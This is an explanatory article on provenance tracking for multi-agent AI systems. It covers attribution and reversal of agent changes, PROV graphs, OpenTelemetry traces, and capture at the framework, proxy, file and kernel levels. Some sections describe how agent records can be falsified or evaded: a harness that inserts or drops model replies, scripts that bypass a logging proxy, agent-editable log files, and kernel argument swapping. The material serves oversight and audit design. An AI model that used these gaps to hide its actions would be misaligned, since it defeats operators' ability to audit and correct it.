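# Provenance tracking for multi-agent AI systems: tracing and reversing what agents change

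## What it means to attribute and reverse an agent's action

Provenance tracking for multi-agent AI systems means recording what AI agents do to shared data and services in enough detail that an operator can later tell which agent made a change and whether anyone can undo it. It borrows from database recovery, auditing and computer security. It matters more when several agents work on the same records, because one agent's mistake then becomes another agent's input.

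### Agents, tools and shared state

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are ordinary software functions such as a database query, a file edit or a payment request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a structured request, called a tool call. A host program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may influence the next step. Some calls only read data, while others make a state change, which is a lasting alteration to a file, database, account or other system.

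Two agents that use the same database can affect each other without exchanging messages, because one can read what the other wrote. Agents also hand work to one another. Fortune (2026) described businesses set up by the company Andon Labs in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and sub-agents handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants that runs from a person through one or more agents to the final action. The chain may cross a trust boundary, where control of systems and records passes to a party that the other side need not trust, as when an order is sent to another company.

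### The running example

A company's stock record for one product correctly lists 400 units in Bay 2. A stock agent, whose job is to keep such records up to date, wrongly changes the quantity to 40, although all 400 units remain in stock throughout this example. A human employee then moves the goods to Bay 7 and updates the location in the record. Next, a purchasing agent reads the record. The purchasing manager has given this agent a budget and a standing rule to bring stock back up to 400, so it orders 360 units from an outside supplier at $20 each, or $7,200 in total. The supplier's own agent accepts the order, books a carrier for a non-refundable $150 and emails a confirmation.

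*AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported that Amazon's marketplace for business software now lets companies give agents a budget and rules for choosing what to buy.

### Who did it: four questions

Ask who is behind the unwanted order, and the answer depends on which of four things the questioner wants to know.

The purchasing agent created the order through a tool call, and a log of tool calls is enough to establish that. But this finding can mislead. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which then reaches an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log records B's call but not A's instruction or the selection of the add-on, so an auditor can identify B as the executor but can't trace what led to the call.

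The purchasing manager authorised the order through the budget and the reorder rule. Surapani and colleagues arrange such grants of authority in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tool at the end. They keep this authority graph separate from a second graph that records where information came from. The separation matters for the stock error because the stock agent could edit stock records but had no authority over purchasing, yet its number set the size of the order. An investigator who followed only the permissions would never reach the stock agent.

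Authorisation also has to cover the particular action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that requires a person to approve external emails with attachments in advance, through a grant that names the recipient and the file. One email goes out after a user clicks a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues grants has no matching grant. The click is evidence that something happened in an interface under somebody's account, but not that anyone approved that recipient and that file. Even a proper grant wouldn't establish what the approver understood. By the same reasoning, a click on "Reorder stock?" would be poor evidence that a manager had approved 360 units at $20. Anthropic used a broader restriction with its shopkeeping agent Claudius, which could research suppliers on the web but had no access to a payment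 interface, so it had to go to a human before every purchase.

Establishing from records who carried out an action and on whose behalf is record attribution, and it covers the two questions so far. Causal attribution asks for more: whose action made the outcome happen, so that without it the outcome would have differed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

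κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised and other conditions held fixed where that is meaningful. Their parties are people and firms, but the subtraction works for single agents too. Suppose the purchasing agent applies its rule without fail. Take away the stock agent's edit and the record stays at 400, no order goes out, and κ = 1 − 0 = 1. Take away the human's change of location and the order goes out anyway, so κ = 0, although that edit touched the same record between the error and the order.

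The purchasing agent is harder to assess because its κ depends on the comparison. If its decision is deleted, no order is placed, so κ = 1 again. If it is replaced by another purchasing agent that does the same job properly with the same false number, the order still goes out, so κ = 0. Hu and colleagues ask for an intervention that preserves the party's role, which arguably favours the second comparison and singles out the stock agent. Either way, someone has to choose the comparison, and no log contains that choice. Hu and colleagues treat κ as a theoretical anchor that an investigator approximates but never observes directly.

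The answerable party need not be any of the three agents and managers named so far. AI agents are not legal entities, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes ways to bind an agent's actions to a person or corporation that is one. With such a binding, the supplier would turn to the buying company. But the binding only identifies a party, and the paper concedes that it does not settle how to allocate liability. Inside the company, responsibility might fall on whoever gave the stock agent write access with no check on a 90 per cent drop. Hu and colleagues would make that depend on foresight as well as causation. In their scheme, a party carries a share of responsibility only for harms that a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated, and any unassigned responsibility falls to the institutions that could have closed the gap.

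### Three kinds of reversal

The simplest way to undo the error is rollback, which restores an earlier saved state. Restoring a backup taken before the stock agent's edit brings back 400 units, but it also brings back Bay 2, undoing a person's correct change.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) measured this effect on four text files. An agent edited each file, and a later writer then edited a separate paragraph. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work in all four. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. The four files differed only in character set and line endings, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but not how often it works in practice.

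Such a merge is a small instance of selective repair, which removes one action and its consequences while keeping unrelated later work. The correct stock record is 400 units in Bay 7. The record has never been in that state, so no backup contains it and somebody has to compute it. Software could write 400 back if the quantity is still 40. It has to check the quantity alone, because the new location would make a comparison of the whole record fail. If someone has meanwhile sold five units and entered 35, the quantity check also fails, and a person must decide whether the true figure is 395.

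The consequences are harder to reverse because the order is in the supplier's system. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: someone recorded the prior state in full; the party undoing the action can already write that state back without another person's help; and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The order fails the second requirement because the buyer cannot write to the supplier's database, and the third because the supplier's agent has already booked a carrier.

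When an action can't be erased, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that counteracts it. The supplier cancels the order and refunds the $7,200, but this doesn't recover the $150. The two firms can argue over who bears that loss, and a supplier may waive its claim out of goodwill, but this only changes who loses the money.

| Effect | Best available remedy | What stays |
|---|---|---|
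| Quantity changed from 400 to 40 | Selective repair to 400, keeping Bay 7 | Nothing in the stock record |
| Order for 360 units, $7,200 | Compensation, if the supplier agrees | An order and a cancellation in both firms' books |
| Carrier booking | None | A $150 loss |
| Confirmation email | A correction | Whatever its readers learned or did |

Researchers disagree about how to classify the email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable, because a correction can follow it, and reserves "irreversible" for cases such as settled payments and unique data deleted without a backup. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The first classification depends on whether the sender can reach an acceptable state, and the second on whether anyone can recall the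 information. The first seems more useful for a routine order confirmation, but it would be badly misleading for a leaked customer list.

Zhai and colleagues separate the agent's context, which the operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which the operator can restore only in part. If the operator cuts back only the purchasing agent's context, to the moment before it read 40, the order remains in place but the agent has no trace of having placed it. If the record still holds 40, the agent may well order a second time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, further distinguishes between reverting stored facts, compensating a half-finished workflow, and undoing an external effect such as a payment or deletion. It found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that rollback of external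 effects was rarer still.

### A trace is not yet provenance

Attribution and repair both need a particular kind of record. A trace records the steps of a run in order, such as prompts, tool calls and results. Provenance records how something came to be by linking data, actions and those who acted. The web standards body W3C publishes a general vocabulary for provenance, called PROV.

In the example, a trace would list the human's move to Bay 7, then the purchasing agent's read, then the order. That sequence doesn't show that the number 360 came from the false quantity, or that the new location was irrelevant to it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count order in time as a link. It also sorts links by origin, which determines how far each can be relied on. Software can record a link as the agent runs, such as which version of a record a call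 used. An agent can declare a link, for instance by giving low stock as its reason for ordering, but a model may cite something it did not use or act on something it never mentions. A person or a model can also infer a link afterwards.

Causal dependence nearly always has to be inferred. A log can establish that a sub-agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. To find that out, someone has to rerun the purchasing agent with 400 in the record, or track the flow of information through the run by other means. Wang and colleagues conclude that an operator who wants causal answers should keep logs at the level of single steps and spend the money on the means to rerun those steps, because more detailed logs still wouldn't establish causal dependence.

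### Intact records and complete records

An investigator who has these links still has to trust the log that stores them, which requires both integrity (nobody has changed the entries since they were written) and completeness (every event was recorded). A tamper-evident log protects integrity but not completeness. It typically uses a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. Whoever writes the log could still change an entry and rebuild the chain from there, so an outside party should hold a copy of a recent hash.

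In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an integrity check would detect false records written by a coding agent's harness, the program that executes the model's tool calls and also writes the record. They added a hash chain over the record, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. Records can also have gaps without deliberate tampering. The unmodified harness SWE-agent refused certain replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and stored neither the reply nor its own refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and each of the resulting records looked orderly.

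Zhao and colleagues prove that the limit is fundamental. Suppose the stock agent made one permitted edit and logged it. The log would be identical, signatures included, if the agent had also made a second edit without permission and left it out. No sound rule that reads only this log can therefore certify that every edit had permission. Refuting that claim is easier, since it takes only one authenticated edit and a complete list of permissions, none of which covers that edit.

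Certification needs a component outside the agent's control that keeps its own ledger. A database that logs every write it receives could do this for the stock record. Dai and colleagues kept such a ledger at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on its surroundings, then checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records, but it can only cover what passes through those points. In an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, they found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) aims to prevent omissions with a design in which the component that permits actions returns an approval only after the record of that approval is in durable storage.

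### What has to happen before a reversal

Repairing the stock error therefore depends on records made before anyone notices it. The system must record the stock agent's write when it happens, including the old value, because an entry that reads only "record updated" identifies the agent but doesn't show what to restore. (Event sourcing, a design in which the log of changes is the master copy, keeps that value recoverable by default.) The records must also link the write to the purchasing agent's read, and that read to the order. Otherwise, the repair will correct only the stock record, and 360 surplus units will still arrive. The operator must keep these entries complete and unaltered until someone finds the error, which for a stock figure may not happen until the next physical count.

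Somebody then has to interpret the records. The log would look the same if 360 units had really gone missing and the stock agent had been right, so the only way to find out is to check the shelf in Bay 7. Reversing the change before that check risks replacing a true number with a false one. Most of what this sequence needs cannot be supplied afterwards. *Always-On Agents* observes that a system has to record the references rollback needs when the agent acts, and that a system that fails to do so cannot offer rollback even in principle.

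## How a provenance graph records who changed what

To repair the stock error, an operator has to trace the unwanted order back to the stock agent's edit, then find everything that edit affected. A provenance graph stores data, actions and agents as nodes joined by typed links, so the operator can do both by following the links. PROV, a widely adopted vocabulary for such graphs, has been a W3C Recommendation (a finished standard) since April 2013. It predates AI agents built on language models, and much of the later work extends it.

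### The PROV data model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sorts nodes into three classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a printed book. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. People and organisations count as agents, so this class includes the purchasing manager and the buying company as well as the two AI agents.

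The words "fixed aspects" matter for a database, where values change. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge are two entities, and the drive between the cities is an activity that used the first and generated the second. Likewise, the quantities 400 and 40 are two entities, even though they occupied the same field. If the graph combined them into a single node, it would not show which value the purchasing agent had read.

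PROV has seven core relations, and all of them occur in the stock example.

| Relation | What it links | In the stock example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it consumed | The purchase used the quantity 40 |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | The quantity 40 was generated by the edit |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier one that influenced it | The order was derived from the quantity 40 |
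| wasInformedBy | An activity to an earlier one whose output it used | The purchase was informed by the edit |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to an agent responsible for it | The edit was associated with the stock agent |
| wasAttributedTo | An entity to an agent responsible for it | The order was attributed to the purchasing agent |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent to the one that delegated the work | The purchasing agent acted on behalf of the manager |

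PROV defines generation as the instant when an entity's production ends, and usage as the instant when an activity begins to consume an entity. The entity could not have affected the activity before then. So if the purchasing agent had read the record at 10:02 and the stock agent had finished its edit at 10:05, the edit could not explain that purchase. Whoever delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but PROV does not specify how much.

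### The stock error as a graph

Thirteen statements cover the case inside the buying company. They use PROV's notation, with the later item first and what it came from second.

```
wasGeneratedBy(qty_40, edit)
wasDerivedFrom(qty_40, qty_400)
wasAssociatedWith(edit, stock_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(stock_agent, company)

wasGeneratedBy(bay_7, move)
wasDerivedFrom(bay_7, bay_2)
wasAssociatedWith(move, employee)

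used(purchase, qty_40)
used(purchase, bay_7)
wasAssociatedWith(purchase, purchasing_agent, reorder_rule)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing_agent, purchasing_manager)
wasGeneratedBy(order, purchase)
wasDerivedFrom(order, qty_40)
```

Here `move` is the employee's change to the location in the record. The purchase used both the location and the quantity because the agent's query returned the whole record. The reorder rule is in the optional third position, which PROV reserves for a plan, the steps an agent intended to follow.

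The backward query starts at the order and follows its `wasGeneratedBy` link to the purchase, then continues to the purchasing agent, the reorder rule and the purchasing manager. These records show who placed the order and on whose behalf. The query also follows two `used` links. One leads to `qty_40`, and from there to the edit, the stock agent, the company and `qty_400`, the value to restore. The other leads to `bay_7` and the employee's change. The query can go no further because nobody recorded what the stock agent had read before it wrote 40. If the agent had copied the number from a misprinted delivery note, a fuller graph would include the note, and the search for the error would continue.

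This walk returns two edits, one of which was correct and had nothing to do with the order. A walk along wasDerivedFrom alone gives a better result, because it goes from the order to `qty_40` to `qty_400` and leaves out the employee. But it depends on the last statement in the list, which neither the database nor the ordering tool could log by itself. W3C warns that an entity need not derive from everything its activity used, and gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never applies it to the canvas. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation. Here an investigator could check the arithmetic, since the target of 400 minus 40 gives the 360 units in the order.

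The forward query starts at `qty_40` and follows the links in reverse. One activity, the purchase, used that value, and it generated one order for $7,200. If another agent had read the 40 to prepare a stock valuation, the query would also find the valuation through its own used link. A read that no software logged would be missing from the result, with no sign of the gap. The query also stops at the boundary of the company's systems, so it misses the carrier booking, which is in the supplier's systems. The confirmation email joins the graph only if somebody links it to the order.

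Both answers depend on how much of the database counts as one entity, a choice made before the first statement is recorded. If each node were a version of the whole record, the versions would run from 400 in Bay 2, to 40 in Bay 2, to 40 in Bay 7, each derived from the one before. A forward query from the faulty version would then return the employee's change as a consequence of the error, because that change lies on the path between the error and the order. An operator who removed every consequence would reset the location to Bay 2. PROV also allows each field to be its own entity, which takes more links but here keeps the employee's correct edit out of the repair.

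PROV also makes both the activity and the time optional in a wasGeneratedBy statement, so a valid graph can record that a quantity of 40 appeared at 10:05 without naming the edit that produced it. A product that conforms to PROV may therefore still be useless for attribution. PROV does let a designer group statements into a bundle, which is itself an entity with its own provenance. In W3C's example, two bundles describe the same published document, one from its authors' perspective and one from the perspective of the publication process, and each is attributed to its source. A company could similarly keep the database's record of the edits separate from the agent software's record and check the two for discrepancies.

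### PROV-AGENT and the printing workflow at Oak Ridge

The stock graph represents the purchasing agent's entire decision as a single node called `purchase`. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends PROV with classes for what happens inside such a node. It takes its terms from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

An AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent. Two new activity classes represent a tool execution (AgentTool) and a single model call (AIModelInvocation). Prompts and responses are entities, and the AIModel class holds the model's name, provider and settings. PROV's existing relations connect these nodes. A model call uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, which is attributed to the agent. A tool execution is associated with the agent and informed by one or more model calls.

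In the stock error, this would make `purchase` a tool execution that placed the order, informed by a model call whose prompt included the record and whose response requested 360 units. An investigator could open the prompt to check whether the number 40 had reached the model. The same graph also records ordinary computing tasks, with details such as which processor ran them. Souza and colleagues argue that agent frameworks that save prompts and responses usually keep them apart from the rest of the workflow, so nobody can trace a bad response to the work that relied on it.

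The test case was a control system for a metal 3D printer, under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer as it is printed. A physics model running on the laboratory's high-performance computers predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layers, and an analysis routine scores them. An agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o, a cloud-hosted model, and chooses a setting. Each decision becomes an input to the next, over as many as thousands of layers, so the effects of one bad choice can spread through the part.

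The evaluation used a distributed workflow that imitates this system, because the live connection from the sensors to the simulation was still in development. It consisted of five example queries:

- the full history of a decision, back to the first sensor reading
- the options and stated reasoning behind the decision on layer 2
- the prompt and response behind a surprising decision
- the later activities that a decision influenced
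- the origin and spread of faulty data

Souza and colleagues described the path each query takes through the graph and showed one query running in a chat window. They demonstrated that the graph's records connect on one workflow, but they did not measure overhead or plant known errors to test how often a query would find them. The data model can hold the version of each agent's tools, but the prototype stored only the agent's identifier and name, so an investigator couldn't tell whether someone had changed a tool between two runs.

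The fourth and fifth queries would return many results. Each layer's decision used the previous layer's decision, so a forward walk from layer 2 reaches every later layer, including any where the agent would have chosen the same setting anyway. For a part with thousands of layers, this barely narrows the search.

### Nine relations, and what PROV lacks

PROV-AGENT adds new kinds of node but keeps PROV's links. A survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine kinds of link for agent runs and matches each to its nearest PROV counterpart.

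| Relation | In the stock example | Nearest in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The purchasing step received the quantity and the location | used (same meaning) |
| Generate | The tool call produced the order | wasGeneratedBy (same meaning) |
| Derive | 360 is the target of 400 less the recorded 40 | wasDerivedFrom (same meaning) |
| Depend-on | With 390 in the record, the order would have been for 10 units | used (weaker) |
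| Trigger | With 400 in the record, there would have been no order | wasInformedBy (weaker) |
| Update | 40 replaced 400 in the same field | wasRevisionOf (weaker) |
| Invalidate | After a physical count, nobody may rely on the claim that 40 units remain | wasInvalidatedBy (weaker) |
| Support | A record of 40 justifies the claim that stock is below target | None |
| Contradict | A count of 400 and a record of 40 cannot both be right | None |

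Trigger is a claim about whether a step would have happened otherwise, and Depend-on is a claim about how it would have turned out. PROV's links record only that data passed between places. Pairing Trigger with wasInformedBy is debatable, since wasStartedBy, in PROV's extended vocabulary, seems closer because it names the entity that set an activity off. But PROV has no test for when a start counts as caused.

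Update and Invalidate differ from PROV in narrower ways. Update links two values at the same address, whether or not they resemble each other. In PROV, invalidation ends an entity's existence, whereas the survey's Invalidate keeps a discredited item in the record and marks it as unusable from a certain time. An auditor needs that item because the purchasing agent acted on the 40 before it was discredited.

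PROV has no counterpart to Support and Contradict because it treats content as opaque, and deciding whether either relation holds requires comparing the content of two items. An item can support a decision even if it is false. A record of 40 units, taken as given, justifies reordering even though the shelf holds 400. An item can also influence a decision without supporting it. If an agent ordered extra units because Bay 7 is large, the order would depend on the location, but the location is not evidence that anything is missing.

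The survey's own list has a more serious omission for tracing who changed what. Wang and colleagues considered a relation linking an action to the policy that authorised it, and another for responsibility under delegation. They left both out because existing work expresses them only indirectly, and describe them as open candidates. An operator who adopted the nine relations would still need PROV's wasAssociatedWith and actedOnBehalfOf, as would one using tools that trace only evidence. The survey defines a reduced view of the graph that keeps support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation but drops the actor's identity. This view can help an auditor judge whether the order was justified, but it doesn't show which agent placed it.

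The survey reports three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use, such as debugging, audit and recovery. None of the benchmarks in its catalogue of 26 works tests a complete chain of provenance. It also found no reported protection against later alteration of traces in any of the provenance and monitoring systems it compares, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the traces.

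The evidence for these gaps is uneven. Wang and colleagues started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations in both directions until they had 71, of which 17 were preprints. They did not search databases systematically, so their tables may omit existing systems. They screened and coded the works themselves, without an independent second coder, and report no measure of agreement. The finding on benchmarks is the best supported because it comes from applying a fixed rule to a published table. The finding on combined uses comes largely from a table that lists only each system's primary purpose, so secondary purposes could be missing. Few of the 71 works deal specifically with several agents at once.

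### Spans and trace identifiers

Software teams already record runs in another form. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, divides a run into spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, and it usually names a parent span, the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for a call to a model. The purchasing agent's run might look like this:

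```
invoke purchasing agent
├─ model call
├─ execute tool: read stock record
├─ model call
└─ execute tool: place order
```

An investigator can tell from this tree that the agent's run started both tool calls, and how long each took. The read and the order are siblings, with no link between them to show that the number the read returned determined the size of the order. An unrelated read, such as one of the weather forecast, would occupy the same position in the tree.

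The stock agent does not appear at all. Monitoring tools link operations on different machines using an identifier that travels with each request in a header. *Trace Context*, a W3C Recommendation since February 2020, defines the header's format. W3C's example is `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`. The four parts are a version number, a trace identifier that stays the same throughout, a parent identifier that changes at every hop, and flags that control sampling, according to http.dev, a reference site on web protocols.

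But the stock agent never sent the purchasing agent a request. It wrote to a database, and the purchasing agent read the result later in a separate run with a separate trace identifier. The PROV graph connects the two runs through `qty_40`, which the first generated and the second used. Their span trees remain unconnected unless a developer links them. OpenTelemetry allows links between spans in different traces, but to add one here the software would need to know which earlier span had written the value. W3C is also standardising Baggage, which passes properties chosen by the developer along with a request. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) listed it as a Candidate Recommendation, one stage short of finished. Because Baggage also travels with requests, it would be lost at the database unless somebody stored it with the record.

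The conventions for generative AI are less settled than Trace Context. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026) reported on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so field names can change. Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces of agents on its platform to customers' own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Fitting each new agent framework to the conventions still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions*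 (2026).

Holloran notes that spans omit prompts, model outputs and tool-call arguments unless a developer chooses to record them. This default is sensible because prompts contain personal data and can exceed storage limits, and a monitoring vendor may control access less tightly than the company controls its own database. However, it limits attribution, since the trace of the purchase would show that an order went out but not that it was for 360 units.

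Spans can still supply much of the data for a provenance graph. Wang and colleagues note that a log entry typically combines a tool call, its arguments and its result. Whoever converts the log has to split each entry into an activity and the entities it used and generated. For the stock error, the entries would also have to include the version of the record that each agent read or wrote.

### Reading a record without acting on it

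Suppose the purchasing manager had instead told the agent to order 360 units every month, whatever the stock, and the agent still looked up the stock record before ordering, perhaps because its instructions required it. The graph would show the same used links and the same order as the stock graph, and the arithmetic check would still pass, because 400 less 40 is 360. But the false quantity in the stock record would not have affected the order. An investigator who relied on the graph would correct the record and expect the surplus orders to stop, but another 360 units would arrive the next month.

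A rerun with 400 in the record distinguishes the two cases, because the order remains under the monthly instruction. One rerun may not be enough, since a model's output can vary between runs.

Used links narrow such testing to the recorded items that a step received. As Wang and colleagues put it, Use over-approximates Depend-on. A step may receive ten items and depend on only one, but that one will be among the ten if the software logged everything the step received. The purchasing step received the quantity and the location, so an investigator has only two values to vary. This works only for dependence on recorded items, not where one step depended directly on another or where the model drew on something it had learned in training.

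A log alone can establish a causal link in one case, when ordinary software starts a step in response to an event, such as a retry after an error. The program's rules then guarantee that the event triggered the step. Suppose the buying company used fixed code, rather than the agent, to compare the quantity with the target and start the purchasing agent only when stock was short. The log alone would then show that the false 40 had triggered the run. The model would still choose how many units to order, and finding out what determined that choice would still take a rerun.

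## How agent actions are captured, and what capture costs

A provenance graph can hold only events that software recorded when they happened. Software can record an agent's actions in four places: inside the framework that runs the agent, at a proxy between the agent and its tools, in the files that change when a command runs, and in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The location determines which links in the stock error are recorded and who could remove them from the record.

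### Code inside the agent framework

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, compared sixteen approaches to logging and found that most embed the recording code in the agent's own runtime or workflow. They cite only two that combine this internal detail with observation from outside the agent.

*ClawTrace* (2026) describes a typical plugin with eight hooks, which are points where the framework runs the plugin's code. They fall at the start and end of each session, model call, tool call and sub-agent. In the purchasing agent's framework, such hooks would record that the model received a stock record containing the number 40 and then asked for 360 units. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) also labels each step with the agent that performed it, and can pass a trace identifier inside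 messages between agents. The IT-operations system in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) doesn't pass such an identifier between its five agents. Each agent writes a separate log, and an investigator has to join them afterwards.

Framework hooks miss whatever happens beyond the tool call. Suppose the stock agent had changed the quantity by writing a short script and running it through a general command tool. The framework would log a successful "run script" call, perhaps with the text of the script, but not the write to the database. It would also miss the actions of any background process the script started.

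The recording code runs in the same program as the agent, so anyone who can change that program can falsify the log at its source, as Dai and colleagues did with their altered harness. Ordinary faults can also leave gaps in the log. ClawTrace's plugin holds events in memory until the agent shuts down and then sends them to storage, so a crash could erase the record of a whole run. Other gaps are deliberate, because monitoring software can be set to keep only a sample of traces. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a monitoring platform built on OpenTelemetry, includes default sampling rates.

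### A proxy between the agent and its tools

A proxy is a separate program that forwards requests and can log each one. It lets an operator trace an agent whose code they can't change. The toolkit in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) relied on source code annotations for open agents, but traced closed ones, such as Codex and Claude Code, through proxies for their model and tool calls and through hooks in the sandboxes where they ran.

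A proxy in front of the stock database would log the request that set the quantity to 40, the login used and the database's reply. It would not log the old value of 400 unless it read the record first, or the agent's reasons unless it also handled the traffic to the model. If both agents used the same login, the log would not show which one made the request. Wang, Sun and colleagues note that records made at such boundaries usually carry less information about the agent, so somebody has to work out which agent each record belongs to.

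An agent can bypass a proxy by running a script that contains the database password and connects directly, which leaves nothing in the proxy's log. The operator can prevent this by giving the password only to the proxy and blocking other network paths to the database. The stock agent could then neither skip the log nor edit it, although the proxy's administrator still could.

### Comparing files before and after a command

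The text of a shell command often doesn't reveal which files the command changed. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps each project in an ordinary folder. When the agent runs a command, the application compares the folder before and after and lists what changed. When the agent uses a tool that names a file, such as an editor, the application links that file to the step. It also stores a SHA-256 hash of each file, so a reader can check later whether the file is still the version that the step produced.

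Each link has a label showing how the application established it. A link is "observed" if a tool named the file or if only one command could have made the change. It is "inferred" if a neighbouring step could also have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's statement. The application never upgrades a declared link. Attribution is least certain where several agents share files, which can happen because up to ten chats can work in one folder at once.

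The comparison detects a change by a file's size or modification time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. It can also miss a command that finishes before the initial scan of the folder does. The log does not yet cover work on rented remote machines. The application scans at most 20,000 files per comparison and fingerprints no file above 512 MB. When it reaches a limit, it marks the affected step so a reader can tell that something may be missing.

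If the stock record were a spreadsheet in such a folder, the log would show that the stock agent's command had changed the file. It would not show the old quantity, 400, because nobody can recover it from a hash. An investigator could therefore use the log to attribute the change but not to reverse it. If the record were in a database on another machine, the folder would stay the same and the comparison would miss the change.

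The agent has no tool that writes to this log. But it runs commands under the researcher's account, and the log is a text file in the project folder, so file permissions alone probably wouldn't stop a command from editing it. Brueckner and colleagues evaluated the assistant's research but didn't evaluate whether the log was complete.

### The operating-system kernel

A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Recording system calls therefore covers scripts and background processes that a framework misses. Most recent tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel after an automatic check that they will terminate and access memory safely.

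*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to follow data between programs through files. It marks the agent's process, then marks every file that process writes and every process that reads such a file. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Langfuse, which traces applications from inside, recorded the agent's run but not the later read, because a file carries no trace identifier. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in all 120 runs.

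The stock error follows the same pattern, but Agent-Warden tracks ordinary files but not network connections, so it could not trace the error past a database server. It also misses files that a program maps directly into memory, and its marks on files do not survive a restart.

CamFlow, a kernel recorder that does cover network connections, links too many events when agents share a database. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) note in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* that records at this level make every output of a program depend on everything the program has read. A database server reads requests from all its users, so the graph would link the purchasing agent's query to the stock agent's edit, but also to every earlier edit by anyone, to any product. CamFlow can reduce this problem by adding a program's own log lines to the graph, and Pasquier and colleagues name the database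 Postgres as one program whose logs would be suitable.

Kernel recording is hard but not impossible to evade. A program can pass the kernel a harmless file name, then swap it for another after the recorder has read it and before the kernel acts. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one argument that a program could swap in this way. Hooks at the kernel's internal security checks resist this trick because the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments by then.

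An intruder with administrator rights can also stop the recorder and destroy any records still in memory. Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit* (2024), measured how many records were at risk at any moment. In their two tests, CamFlow held about 280,000 to 435,000, nearly a second of activity. Their own recorder, eAudit, held several hundred, of which only 2 to 11 concerned the most security-critical calls.

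### The semantic gap, and how AgentSight bridges it

A framework log contains the agent's instructions and stated reasons but not every effect, while a kernel log contains the effects without the reasons. If the stock agent runs a script, the framework log might contain the instruction "correct the stock level" and a successful tool call, while the kernel log contains a new process and a connection to the database server. Neither log shows that the connection carried out the instruction. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap.

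AgentSight records both sides from outside the agent's code. One set of probes attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses, where it copies prompts and responses in readable form. Another set, in the kernel, records events such as new processes, opened files and network connections, and keeps only those that belong to the agent or its descendants. The software then matches the two streams using three signals:

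- whether the process descends from the agent
- whether the event followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the system call

A second language model reads the combined trace and reports anything suspicious.

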